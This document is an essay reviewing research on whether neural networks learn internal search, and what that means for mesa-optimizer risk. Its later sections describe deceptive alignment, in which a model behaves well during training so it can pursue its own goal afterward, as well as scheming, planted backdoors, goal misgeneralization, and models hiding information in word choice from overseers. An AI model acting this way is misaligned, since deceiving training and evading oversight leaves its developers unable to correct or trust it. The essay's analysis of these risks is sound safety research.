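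The rules for moving pieces therefore carried over to new positions much better than the judgment of which move is best. We'd expect this from a network that relies mostly on learned patterns of good play. But a network that searched and then judged the resulting positions by learned patterns would also choose worse moves in new positions.

Horde is even less informative about search, because the network's input can't indicate that the goal has changed. Ordinary Stockfish searches but can't play Horde at all, because it looks for a checkmate that is impossible without a king.

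### Rarity and difficulty

In *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (April 2026), Cunningham classifies tasks by difficulty and by how rarely people face them. He proposes that rarity is a relatively better predictor of a language model's failures than of a person's, so he expects altered chess rules to hurt a model more than a person.

A rare task can still be easy for a model if it splits into common ones. Few documents contain a sentence requesting both the product of two numbers and the capital of Bolivia, but a model can answer each part separately. Cunningham suggests that this also explains why models tend to fail at tasks that take people a long time, because a long task is more likely to contain at least one rare part. If 2% of parts are so rare that a model fails at them, it will succeed at about 36% of tasks with 50 parts.

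Random slips produce the same curve, so accuracy at different lengths can't distinguish the two explanations. We can distinguish them by giving the model each problem several times. If its errors are random slips, they will occur in different places on each attempt and it will sometimes succeed, whereas if it can't do some part of the problem, it will fail every time.

The evidence is mixed on whether a problem's rarity or its difficulty better predicts that a model will fail on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, and Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. In the comparison of Qwen2.5 models on multiplication, however, difficulty mattered more as the models grew. Accuracy depended less on how often a product appeared in text and more on whether it involved carrying.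 Rarity may therefore predict the failures of small models better than those of large ones.

### What the tests show about algorithms and search

When a network succeeds on much longer or newly combined inputs, it has almost certainly learned something more general than a list of cases, but its success doesn't show which algorithm it learned. A rule that works only on certain problems, such as keeping to the left wall in mazes without loops, can pass a test that includes only those problems. Failure is harder to interpret, because a network with a correct algorithm can still fail through accumulated errors, untrained position vectors, too few layers or an awkward answer format. A gradual decline in accuracy with a constant error rate per step suggests occasional errors in a general procedure. A collapse suggests a limit, though not necessarily the limit of what the network has memorized.

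Even a clear pass is little evidence of search, because most of the algorithms in these tests don't search. For addition, copying and the Tower of Hanoi, a known rule gives the one correct next step at each point. Sorting and finding the most common symbol do involve comparing items, but only ones already in the text, and without working out what would follow from choosing one.

Failure on longer problems is also weak evidence that a model isn't searching, because models that do search can fail on them. For example, the transformers that learned to search graphs can search only a limited distance because they have a fixed number of layers. For the same reason, the BT4 chess network's trouble with long checkmates doesn't show whether it searches.

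A better behavioral test for search would keep solution length fixed and vary the number of plausible alternatives at each step. More alternatives should make the problem harder for a network that compares them, but not for one that follows a known rule. The Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing differ in the number of alternatives, but they also differ in how often they appear on the web, so the test would need new puzzles that are equally unfamiliar.

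## Whether training favors search over its alternatives

When several methods can solve a task, the one a network learns depends on how it is trained. Training might favor search even where heuristics or stored answers would work. The best-known argument for this is based on compression.

### The compression argument

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training tends to favor simple solutions, and that search is a simple way to produce complicated behavior. For example, a program could get through a long maze by following a list of every turn, but a procedure for finding a path through any maze takes only a few lines. If training favored short descriptions strongly enough, it could produce a program that solves all mazes after training on only one. Chess is similar, because searching the promising moves works in every position. The argument doesn't apply to random labels, because nothing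 shorter than the full list would reproduce them.

They also give a toy model of why varied tasks should favor search. It measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Training has *P* bits to spend on *N* kinds of situation. It can spend f(x) of them on building a network that applies *x* bits of its own whenever a situation arises, and divide the rest among the *N* situations. Each situation then gets

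(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose *P* is 1,000 bits, each bit of search takes 20 bits to build, and the network can apply at most 30 bits of search. Full search then takes 600 bits to build, which leaves 400 to divide among the situations. With 10 situations, a network without search gets 1,000/10 = 100 bits for each, and one with full search gets 400/10 + 30 = 70. With 100 situations, the network without search gets 10 bits for each, and the one with full search gets 34.

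Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable assumptions. The most important here is that every situation needs a completely different policy. Each of Llama3-8B's arithmetic rules applies to many sums, so training doesn't have to learn it again for each new sum. If heuristics can be shared like this, *N* is much smaller than the number of distinct problems.

They also list reasons why training might not produce search. Developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it once, which favors doing most of the optimization during training and leaving the model with well-tuned heuristics. A penalty on running time would have the same effect. And gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of its parts are in place.

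### Vendrov's reply

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov objects that the compression argument uses the wrong measure of simplicity. The usual measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given behavior, regardless of how long that program takes to run. One of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list at random until it is in order, which could take longer than the age of the universe for a list of 30 names. Vendrov thinks people expect search because human programmers like short programs, which are easy to write and analyze.

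Gradient descent works under different limits. Developers fix the number of layers, the amount of computation in each and the memory for intermediate results, and training adjusts the parameters to get the best results within those limits. A policy with a long description isn't penalized for its length if it fits, but search uses computation that could have gone into a better direct policy. For example, a chess network that divided its capacity equally among 30 legal moves could use only a thirtieth of it on each.

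Vendrov makes an exception for domains with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes. If there are no shortcuts to learn, a network loses little by searching, and even a slight preference for simplicity could then lead training to favor search. This exception fits the evidence well. Researchers have found a fairly complete search procedure in two networks, one that solves Sokoban levels and one that searches graphs designed to rule out simple shortcuts. Ordinary text is full of regularities, and only a small part of it has none.

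Vendrov points out that evolution, often cited as a process that produced searchers, had to fit the plan for a brain into a genome, which limited the plan's description length. Gradient descent, by contrast, sets every parameter directly. A reader thought this overestimated the genome's importance, since search seems useful to people in its own right. Vendrov answered that humans owe their success more to language and accumulated culture than to individual skill at search.

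Vendrov was less sure about AlphaZero's policy network. He expected that it didn't search, but noted that it had been trained to imitate the results of a search. Researchers later found look-ahead in Leela's similar network, which suggests that he was right to hesitate.

### Heuristics that work for many goals

Wentworth replied that Vendrov was picturing a crude kind of search, which generates whole plans and throws out the bad ones. Efficient search uses heuristics to avoid most of that work. A heuristic that helps with driving routes is no use for moderating an online debate, but Wentworth argued that search can still be general because there are general methods for producing heuristics, so a network doesn't have to learn a new set for every task.

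The best-understood method is problem relaxation: drop some of the constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use its solution as a guide to the original one. Suppose a program is looking for the shortest drive from Los Angeles to Seattle. If it ignores the requirement to stay on roads, the shortest route from any city is a straight line, which is easy to calculate. The program can then compare two places to go first:

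| First stop | Road distance from Los Angeles | Straight line to Seattle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 380 miles | 680 miles | 1,060 miles |
| Phoenix | 370 miles | 1,110 miles | 1,480 miles |

Phoenix is slightly closer to Los Angeles than San Francisco is, but the program explores routes through San Francisco first because A\* also takes into account the estimated distance remaining. It gets this estimate by ignoring some of the problem's constraints. For a maze, it can ignore the walls, and for planning a day, it can ignore everything except the free slots in a calendar.

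Wentworth adds that heuristics tend to depend on the environment more than on the goal. Straight-line distance is a good guide for a trip between almost any two cities, and someone with little free time should check their calendar first, whether they are planning a meeting or a vacation. A network could therefore learn a few heuristics and reuse them for many goals.

Wentworth also argues that search problems contain smaller search problems. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle might consist of a route to Sacramento and another from there. A procedure that accepts any start and destination can call itself to solve both parts, but one with a fixed destination can't. He concludes that if training produces search at all, it should favor the general-purpose kind.

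Vendrov conceded that the existence of general methods for producing heuristics was a strong argument for expecting something like A\* inside trained networks, despite the extra computation, and said it had changed his mind substantially. He accepted the argument from smaller problems only for recurrent networks, which can run the same components repeatedly. A standard transformer would need a separate copy of the procedure in later layers for each level of recursion. (This reservation would be weaker for looped transformers.) He still thought the compression argument was wrong for current machine learning.

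The two are closer than this suggests, because the better a network's heuristics are, the less its computation counts as search in Vendrov's sense.

### Small parameters and short descriptions

The remaining dispute was whether gradient descent favors short descriptions at all. Wentworth argued that it does, indirectly. If a solution needs only some of a network's parameters, the others can take any value, so many settings of the parameters implement that solution. Training starts from a random setting and is more likely to reach a solution that many settings implement than one that few do.

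Vendrov thought networks generalize for another reason. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, which favors solutions with a low L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. A solution with a low norm can still need a long description. The parameters (10, 0, 0, 0) are easy to describe and have a norm of 10, while (0.31, −0.47, 0.22, 0.58) take longer to write down and have a norm of 0.84.

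Vendrov also proposed a test. If training favored solutions that leave most parameters free, developers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but its performance dropped sharply after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq, another researcher in the discussion, replied that a solution's region would be very large even if only half of the directions were free. The free directions also needn't match individual parameters. If only the sum of two parameters matters, one can rise as the other falls without any effect, but deleting either one would still change the result. Vendrov's figure dates from 2022, and much smaller models have since outperformed GPT-3, though they learned from more data and weren't compressed copies of it.

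Bushnaq had some mathematics suggesting that low norm and short description might be nearly equivalent. In a network with many spare parameters, the region around a solution is wider when the network uses fewer and smaller independent features. That resembles a measure of complexity, though he wasn't sure it was Kolmogorov's. Vendrov said it would be a crux for him if pressure toward low norm and pressure toward short description turned out to be roughly equivalent.

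Training could favor short solutions without favoring search, because a short solution need not use search. For example, a network trained with weight decay to add numbers modulo 113 first memorized pairs of numbers, then replaced them with a compact algorithm that used trigonometry instead of search.

### The smallest circuit

Training might favor small computations instead of short descriptions. The size of a computation can be measured by the number of gates in a Boolean circuit, where each gate combines a few bits. A program can repeat one line a million times, but a circuit needs new gates for every repetition, so a search procedure that takes ten lines of code can require an enormous circuit. A standard transformer is like a circuit in this respect, since it can't reuse a layer within a forward pass.

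Christiano (2018), in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*, asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem, such as predicting a person's behavior, could be a "daemon". A daemon here is a system with goals of its own that predicts well only because doing so serves them. He suspected it could not, because if the circuit's reasoning always concludes that it should predict well, a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and just predict. Hubinger and colleagues later conjectured more broadly that no minimal circuit can be a mesa-optimizer.

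Christiano saw two obstacles to a proof. Nobody had defined "daemon" precisely, and a daemon's reasoning could be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could find the part to remove. He also considered the question more useful as an exercise than important in itself, because realistic training strongly favors simplicity.

Whether the smallest circuit searches depends partly on how much space it takes to store the answers in a table. By the earlier estimate of circuit and table sizes, a table for *n*-bit inputs is smaller than a circuit that computes the answers once the computation takes more than about 2^(n/2) steps. The table is therefore always smaller than a circuit that searches all 2ⁿ possible answers, but for long enough inputs it is larger than one whose search time grows only as a power of *n*. If the task is to predict the moves of an opponent who searches efficiently, a circuit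 that carries out the same search can be much smaller than a table of its results. But a circuit built from good heuristics might be smaller than either.

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger argued that minimal circuits could be dangerous. Suppose the smallest circuit for a varied set of tasks works by learning a policy for each task when it arrives, as a circuit might if it had to classify images using labeled examples in its input. Suppose also that the policy it learns for at least one task is deceptive, meaning that it behaves well in training and harmfully later. Hubinger combines the tasks into a single task that begins by picking one of the originals at random. The smallest circuit for the combined task is the same circuit, so it sometimes behaves deceptively.

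The argument assumes that the smallest circuit searches, and most of the disagreement was about that assumption. One critic asked why the circuit would learn a policy when it could have the right one built in. People use machine learning because they can't write down a good image classifier, but a minimal circuit doesn't have to be one that anyone could write down. Hubinger answered that a table of built-in policies grows with every new task, while a learning procedure doesn't. He thought it would be hard to beat something like gradient descent for finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The critic agreed that a table would lose, but still expected a combination of very good heuristics to win. Another reader noticed that the proof never uses the assumption about search, or any property of deception. It shows only that if a minimal circuit does something on one task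 in a set, some minimal circuit also does it on a single combined task.

Vendrov's objection also applies here, because gradient descent trains a network whose size the developers have already chosen rather than looking for the smallest circuit.

### The path-star experiment

A solution that is short, cheap and accurate may still be one that training can't find. Nagarajan and Bachmann showed this with a task that requires look-ahead but is easy to solve. A path-star graph has a central node with several separate arms. One with two arms might look like this:

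- 5 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 5 → 3 → 9 → 1

The network receives the six links in random order, along with the start (5) and the goal (7), and has to write the path 5, 8, 2, 7. It could follow both arms outward from 5 and choose the one that reaches 7. Working backward from 7 is simpler, since only 2 leads to 7 and only 8 leads to 2. With either method, the network has to find the path before it writes 8, the only token that involves a choice.

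Next-token training undermines this by giving the network the correct earlier tokens. When it has to predict 2, it already has the 8 and can look up the link that starts there. Nagarajan and Bachmann call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its trainer. The network soon uses the cheat to predict every node except the first, so it can still learn to plan only from predicting the first node.

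That node provides a poor training signal because getting most of the steps right doesn't improve the network's prediction. If there are four steps and ten candidate operations for each, there are 10,000 combinations, and only one of them predicts the node. A network inclined to repeat the same operation would have only ten to try, so the difficulty depends on the network's biases. Without the solution, a network can do no better than give each arm the same probability. With five arms, that means a loss of 1.61 nats on a single token.

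Each model was trained on 200,000 graphs and tested on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the share of complete paths that GPT-2 Large, an older language model from OpenAI, got right under three kinds of training.

| Arms | Nodes per path | Next token | All tokens at once | Path written in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
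| 5 | 5 | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

With next-token training, the model did no better than choosing an arm at random. A small transformer trained from scratch and Mamba, which has a different architecture, failed in the same way. When the researchers supplied the first node of a random arm, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, even if it led away from the goal.

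For the "all tokens at once" column, the researchers replaced the earlier answer tokens with blanks, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large often succeeded, but the small transformer solved only the easiest graphs and Mamba solved none. GPT-2 Large's predictions became accurate for the later nodes first, which suggests that it learned to work backward from the goal.

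So even the successful models probably didn't search. In training, they learned to work backward, which never involves a choice between arms, instead of learning to compare the arms. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also distinguishes searching the paths from tracing one back, and attributes the failure to optimization under the next-token objective, since more data doesn't fix it.

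### How far the failure extends

Nagarajan and Bachmann suspected that the same thing happens with stories, where an author may decide on the ending before writing the beginning. A model given the first chapters can learn to predict the ending from them without learning how the ending shaped them. They didn't test this, and said it was unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) confirmed the failure and looked for its cause. The cheat does harm by keeping the network from learning the intermediate steps from the other nodes. It doesn't do harm by overwhelming the network, since a network that had to predict only the first node failed too. The order of the links also mattered. When each arm's links stayed together in order, networks could learn graphs with two arms every time, and graphs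 with up to five arms if the question came before the graph.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) then showed that small changes make the task learnable with next-token training. One is to hide or replace some of the earlier answer tokens. In the example above, a network that has to predict 2 without the 8 can't look up the next link, but it can go back one step from 7. Once it has learned that step, it needs only one more to find the 8. Without such changes, the network had no easier version of the problem to learn from, and it failed even on graphs of nine nodes.

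Frydenlund concludes that the case against next-token prediction is unfounded or at least very limited. As a general claim, this seems right, because ordinary text contains easy and hard versions of many problems. That mix may be how Qwen-3 models learned to choose "an" before "accountant". Frydenlund also thinks easier subproblems of this kind helped the transformers that learned to search graphs. But none of his methods worked well on larger graphs, so his results don't show that next-token training can reliably produce long look-ahead.

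Other researchers changed the training targets. *Multi-token prediction* trains a network to predict several upcoming tokens from each position. Leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 use it, as Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. In their experiments on graphs with two arms of five nodes, accuracy stayed at 50% with next-token training, however much data they used. Predicting one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples. The extra predictions were needed only in training, and the network still wrote one token at a time when tested.

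A proof shows how this works for a simplified two-layer transformer on the smallest such graph. The extra target, the goal itself, gives the first layer a separate signal to attend to the goal, and the second layer then finds the node that leads there. With next-token training, the signals for the two layers are entangled. Larger transformers showed similar attention patterns on graphs with five arms.

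The benefit of training on later tokens depends on the exact objective. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) found that multi-token prediction failed on graphs with five arms of length five, while training a small network to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear gave perfect accuracy. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several objectives with extra token targets made models significantly worse at predicting the next token.

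Huang and colleagues also removed the cheat by using binary trees, in which every node before the goal branches in two. Knowing the previous node no longer determines the next one. Next-token training then began to work, and improved with more data and larger networks, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. They tested two harder tasks as well:

| Training target | Countdown | SAT with three variables per clause |
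|---|---|---|
| Next token | 60.3% | 10.4% |
| Next two tokens | 60.4% | 28.2% |
| Next three tokens | 63.2% | 69.5% |
| Next seven tokens | 64.9% | 87.5% |

SAT is a typical search problem, so the last column is the most suggestive evidence here that changing the objective could favor search. But Huang and colleagues worked out the mechanism only for star graphs, where the network traces a path back from the goal, and nobody has shown that the SAT networks compare possible assignments. Next-token training mostly failed to produce whatever method the SAT networks use in these experiments, even though that method would have lowered the loss.

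## Whether arguments about mesa-optimizer risk need an internal search

The usual worry about mesa-optimizers is that a model will search for ways to achieve an objective its developers didn't choose. This may be less likely if ordinary training mostly leaves networks with heuristics instead of search. But a model might also pursue the wrong objective without searching. In that case, proof that it contains no search would remove only part of the risk.

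### The argument step by step

Hubinger and colleagues' argument has four main steps, which have different requirements. Goal-directed behavior here means behavior that keeps leading to the same outcome when circumstances change, whatever mechanism produces it.

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The model has an objective of its own | Search under the 2019 definition, goal-directed behavior under broader ones |
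| This objective differs from the training objective | Neither |
| The model competently pursues it in new situations | Goal-directed behavior |
| The model behaves well in training in order to pursue it later | Goal-directed behavior and reasoning about the future, which probably involves comparing options |

A model needs search to have an objective only because of how Hubinger and colleagues define their terms. They distinguish a mesa-objective, which a model uses internally to select its outputs, from a behavioral objective, which is whatever the model appears to pursue. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective in the trivial sense of doing what bottle caps do, so the behavioral notion alone is too broad to be useful. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Hubinger called the paper's definition very mechanistic. He also mentioned alternatives such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's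 intentional stance, in which we attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

Hubinger and colleagues focus on search as a working assumption. In a footnote, they write that their ultimate worry is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that a system that searches has enough structure for its objective to be coherent, but consider it unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. One reason to doubt that it is sufficient is that a chess predictor could search for White's best move in order to forecast it. The criterion in that search would describe White's goal, which need not be the predictor's.

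A model can learn the wrong objective without doing any internal search. Suppose every door in an agent's training mazes is red, and the agent gets a reward for reaching a door. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same rewards, so the agent may learn either. In later mazes where the doors are blue and other objects are red, it might go to the red objects. An image classifier that recognizes cows by the grass around them makes the same kind of mistake.

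A measure that discourages search could even make this problem worse. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that penalizing running time would favor heuristics over search, but would also favor simple proxy objectives in any model that still searched. In their example, a child who cares only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much more computation than avoiding it out of a dislike of pain.

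Deceptive alignment, the last step, requires the most of the model. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions: the model's objective must extend beyond the next update to its parameters, the model must understand what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. Their example is an agent on a grid whose goal is to reach corner B, while training rewards it for reaching corner A. The agent runs five times, and training can change it only after the first and second runs. If it goes to A on those two runs and to B afterward, it reaches B three times, whereas if it goes to B on the first run, it reaches B only once because training then changes its goal.

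An agent that works this out has compared two plans, which is at least a small search. A network can behave the same way without planning if somebody plants a backdoor, for example by training it to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. But a backdoor explains only behavior that somebody planted, and the worry about deceptive alignment is that a model will come up with the strategy itself.

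### A wrong goal with no sign of search

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents received a reward only for reaching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

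An agent that runs to the right will sometimes get the coin by accident, so its success rate needs to be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar experiment in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. When the coin was moved, the trained agent got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. That small difference might come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

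Langosco and colleagues also tried to find out what their agent was pursuing. The training method used an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin did not clearly change them. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept going all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave its highest estimate to the position just before the wall. An agent that searched for the position its critic rated highest would have stopped there.

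A rule such as "keep moving right and avoid obstacles" would explain all of this. Langosco and colleagues didn't look for a search inside the network, so they can't rule one out. They say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization. They call the failure "goal misgeneralization" and say it can happen without mesa-optimization.

The formal definition of an agent in "Agents and Devices" needs only a record of what a system did. It compares how well the system's path is explained by an agent heading for some goal and by a device following a fixed policy. In a small grid world, a policy that went to where its goal used to be had a 99.99% probability of being an agent. The probability was 6.7% for a policy that had memorized a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else.

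*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) drops the requirement of reinforcement learning. On its definition, a model misgeneralizes its goal if it has the abilities needed for the intended task in a new setting, but its behavior fits some other goal. The model needn't represent either goal internally. In one example, an agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following it and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. The first failure was worse because the agent could still follow its partner competently.

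Another example involves no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each dialogue included requests for the values of two unknowns, followed by the answer. When prompted to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher produced the question "What's 6?" before giving an answer. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking the user at least one question.

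This shows that a predictor can meet the definition, but also that the definition requires little. Gopher may only have continued a pattern, and it would be odd to expect Gopher to overcome obstacles in order to ask its question. Shah and colleagues add that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

Not everyone would count such cases as part of the same problem. *Formal inner alignment prospectus* includes an argument for reserving the term "inner alignment problem" for the manipulation of an imperfect internal search, and treating the rest as badly chosen training objectives or ordinary failures to generalize. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also separates goal misgeneralization from mesa-optimization, because only a mesa-optimizer may conceal its goal by design. The CoinRun agent doesn't conceal its goal, since anyone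 who moves the coin can see the agent run past it. These distinctions are useful for choosing a remedy, but a competent system with the wrong goal is no less harmful however it is classified.

### Controllers that never search

Demski complained that the 2019 definition left out controllers such as thermostats and missiles, and later proposed a broader category. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* calls a model a mesa-controller if it effectively steers toward an objective by any means, including memorized strategies. Demski argued that if a searcher and a controller are equally effective, they are equally concerning, because the consequences are the same. If controllers turn out to be less dangerous, they are an easier case to guard against.

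He also doubted that anyone could say where search ends. Brute force is at one end of his continuum. Searches guided by heuristics come next, followed by methods such as binary search that exploit a problem's structure, and then calculus, which finds a solution without trying any candidates. Decision trees and lookup tables are at the other end. He preferred to count all of these as search.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that this covers any highly competent policy. Demski then added that a mesa-controller must not be completely myopic, meaning concerned only with its immediate output. A system that answers each question as well as it can, with no regard for what happens afterward, isn't steering the world anywhere, even if some of its answers are bad. This matters for predictors. Training on next tokens scores each prediction separately, so it gives a network no direct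 reason to prefer one future over another. (It can still learn to prepare for later words, as Claude does with rhymes, when this helps it to predict.)

It is hard to deny that a system that doesn't search is as dangerous as a searcher if the two are equally effective, but they may be equally effective only in some situations. A table containing a searcher's choice for every possible situation would be exactly as dangerous as the searcher. A real network that has learned to imitate the searcher matches it reliably only on inputs similar to its training data. If the usual route to a goal is blocked, the searcher can look for another, while the imitator may have no heuristic that works. So evidence that a network doesn't search is somewhat reassuring about how it will behave in new situations, unless its heuristics turn out to be very general.

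Demski gave a reason why internal structure might matter. If a network has learned one harmful habit that happened to work in training, there is little reason to expect its other mistakes to serve the same end, unless it has compressed its strategies into a single explicit objective. On this view, the important property is the explicit objective, which a system can have without search. Demski thought this might be the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer for building a theory, but he still considered mesa-control the general problem to prevent.

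*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) takes a similar approach. Its risk argument uses "internally-represented goals", which include learned reward models and any implicit representation that plays a similar role in a network without a planner. It also identifies a danger specific to planners. If a system plans with a biased estimate of what is good, a better model of the world can make matters worse, because the system then pursues the wrong goal more competently.

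### Whether amortization lowers the risk

Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* makes the most detailed case that systems without direct optimization are safer. He argues that a direct optimizer with enough computing power can depart arbitrarily far from its past behavior, since it does whatever scores best. An amortized system must generalize from solved examples, so he expects it to stay fairly close to what it has done before. If dangerous actions have a low probability in the training data, a larger and better-trained model should reproduce that low probability more accurately. Developers could then influence the model's values by choosing its training data as well as its reward function.

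He also expects amortized systems to improve gradually. Their loss tends to fall as a power of the computation used in training, with sharply diminishing returns. If the loss were proportional to computation to the power −0.05, for example, ten times as much computation would lower it by only 11%. A planner might instead improve a great deal as soon as someone gave it more time.

Both arguments have gaps. Millidge says the main remaining risk is misgeneralization, in which a model wrongly gives dangerous behavior a high probability. But the CoinRun agent, which was an amortized system in his sense, failed in this way. It kept running to the right, as it had in training, even though the correct behavior had changed.

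One of Millidge's readers asked why misgeneralization should be predictable at all. Scaling laws describe performance on data like the training data, and nobody can list all the other kinds of data a model might be given. Average loss can also fall smoothly while a particular ability improves suddenly. If a task takes 100 correct steps, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% raises the success rate from 37% to 90%.

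Another reader pointed out that agents trained by reinforcement learning generate their own data. With more computing power, they explore more and may find the same unwanted solutions that a planner would find. Training then teaches them to repeat those solutions. Removing such solutions from the data could be as hard as preventing a planner from finding them. This objection doesn't apply to models trained only to predict a fixed collection of text, so Millidge's case is strongest for such models.

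It also depends on the network not becoming a direct optimizer. Millidge acknowledged that this could happen unnoticed and lead people to overestimate a model's safety. He expected the lack of repetition in a forward pass to make it difficult, but some evidence now counts against that expectation. Small transformers trained on next-vertex prediction learned to search graphs, and a small recurrent network learned to build and select routes in Sokoban. Looped transformers would also provide more of the repetition he thought was missing. However, the search procedures found so far each work on one kind of problem, and none resembles the unbounded planner he contrasted with amortized systems.

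### Messy goals and deception

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, describes two ways a model might have goals. A model with clean goal-directedness has something like a slot that holds its goal, and a separate engine that works out how to achieve it. With messy goal-directedness, the apparent goal emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations trigger. Carlsmith thinks the difference is a matter of degree, and that people are somewhere in the middle. They can reason about how to do an unfamiliar task, but they also take a cookie as they pass the jar without deciding to.

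Messy goal-directedness doesn't remove the risk, since people are messy and still seek power. But Carlsmith thinks messiness matters for scheming, his term for a model behaving well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. A scheming model's good behavior has to depend on a calculation that it will help the model gain power, and the model has to be ready to abandon that behavior. A chatbot could get much of its reward from habits of helpfulness that involve no such calculation, so scheming may require cleaner goal-directedness than the training tasks do.

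Carlsmith also questions whether a schemer would perform as well as a model that simply wants to do the task. He compares two equally able workers on a factory farm. One is an animal rights advocate who plans to donate his wages to animal charities, and the other enjoys the work. The advocate will probably do the job worse, because his compassion affects both his goals and how he handles the animals. If a model's values affect its abilities in this way, training might favor the model that wants to do the task. But some people do very well at jobs they despise, such as spies inside governments they oppose.

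The same issue affects a later stage of Hubinger and colleagues' argument. They suggest that once a model is fully deceptive, its real objective hardly affects its outputs, so training puts little pressure on the objective and it "crystallizes". In *The goal guarding hypothesis*, Carlsmith notes that this makes most sense if the goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it. In a model where the two are less separate, an update that improved the model's skills might also change its goal.

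A lack of internal search would therefore weaken the deceptive alignment step of the argument most. Even so, a model wouldn't need a general-purpose search within one forward pass to deceive its developers. It could reason about its situation in writing, or apply a strategy it had read about.

### Search spread over many passes

Millidge expected advanced AI to be a hybrid that relies mostly on amortization, as he thought people do. One way to make a hybrid is to put an ordinary program around a language model. Suppose the program asks the model for ten strategies, ten sets of tactics for each strategy and ten first actions for each set of tactics. It then has the model score the resulting 1,000 plans and keeps the best. The whole system has searched, even if each forward pass only continued a text or helped to rate one plan.

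One reader of Millidge's essay worried about designs like this because the model's abstract suggestions would let the planner avoid examining an impossibly large number of detailed actions. Another reader raised the harder-to-classify case of a model that writes a program to solve a problem. The model may produce the code from learned patterns, but the program can then search exhaustively.

With memory and tools, an agent can also save a plan, try the first step, read the result and revise the plan the next day. It may not need to look far ahead. A participant in the same discussion pointed out that long plans tend to fail because small prediction errors grow quickly, and that practical control systems observe the result of each action and adjust. An agent that repeatedly picks a sensible next step could pursue a goal for weeks. The third step of the risk argument depends little on whether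 the search happened within one pass, across a thousand passes or not at all.

Where the search happens matters for oversight. In a hybrid, the goal may be written in a prompt and the rejected plans in a log, where people can read them. But the model's learned preferences, which need not appear in the text, still influence which plans it proposes and how it scores them. Millidge also mentioned that a model might hide information in its choice of words for its later passes to use.

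### Imitation and reward

In essays from 2025 and 2026, Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies AI that would work like a human brain, draws a related contrast between language models and reward-driven planners. A language model learns to predict what a person would write next and outputs its prediction, so it acts much as people do without needing a reason of its own. A reward-driven planner chooses actions for their expected results, so it will lie whenever lying looks useful, unless its reward function gives it a reason not to. Byrnes attributes much of the decent behavior of language models to imitation, and expects AI that gets its abilities from reward-driven planning to be ruthless by default.

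One reply is that people also plan and learn from rewards, yet most aren't ruthless. Byrnes answers that people have innate social drives, such as wanting approval from people they admire, and that nobody yet knows how to give an AI equivalent drives. The March 2026 essay on lookup tables of shallow circuits suggests instead that language models aren't ruthless because they lack the long serial computation needed for general-purpose search.

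The two explanations lead to different predictions. If imitation keeps models decent, more training on rewards should make them more ruthless even if they never develop a central search. If shallow computation does, looped layers and long chains of thought are a bigger concern. Current models have had a lot of reward-based training and write long chains of thought, so it is hard to use their behavior to distinguish the two explanations.

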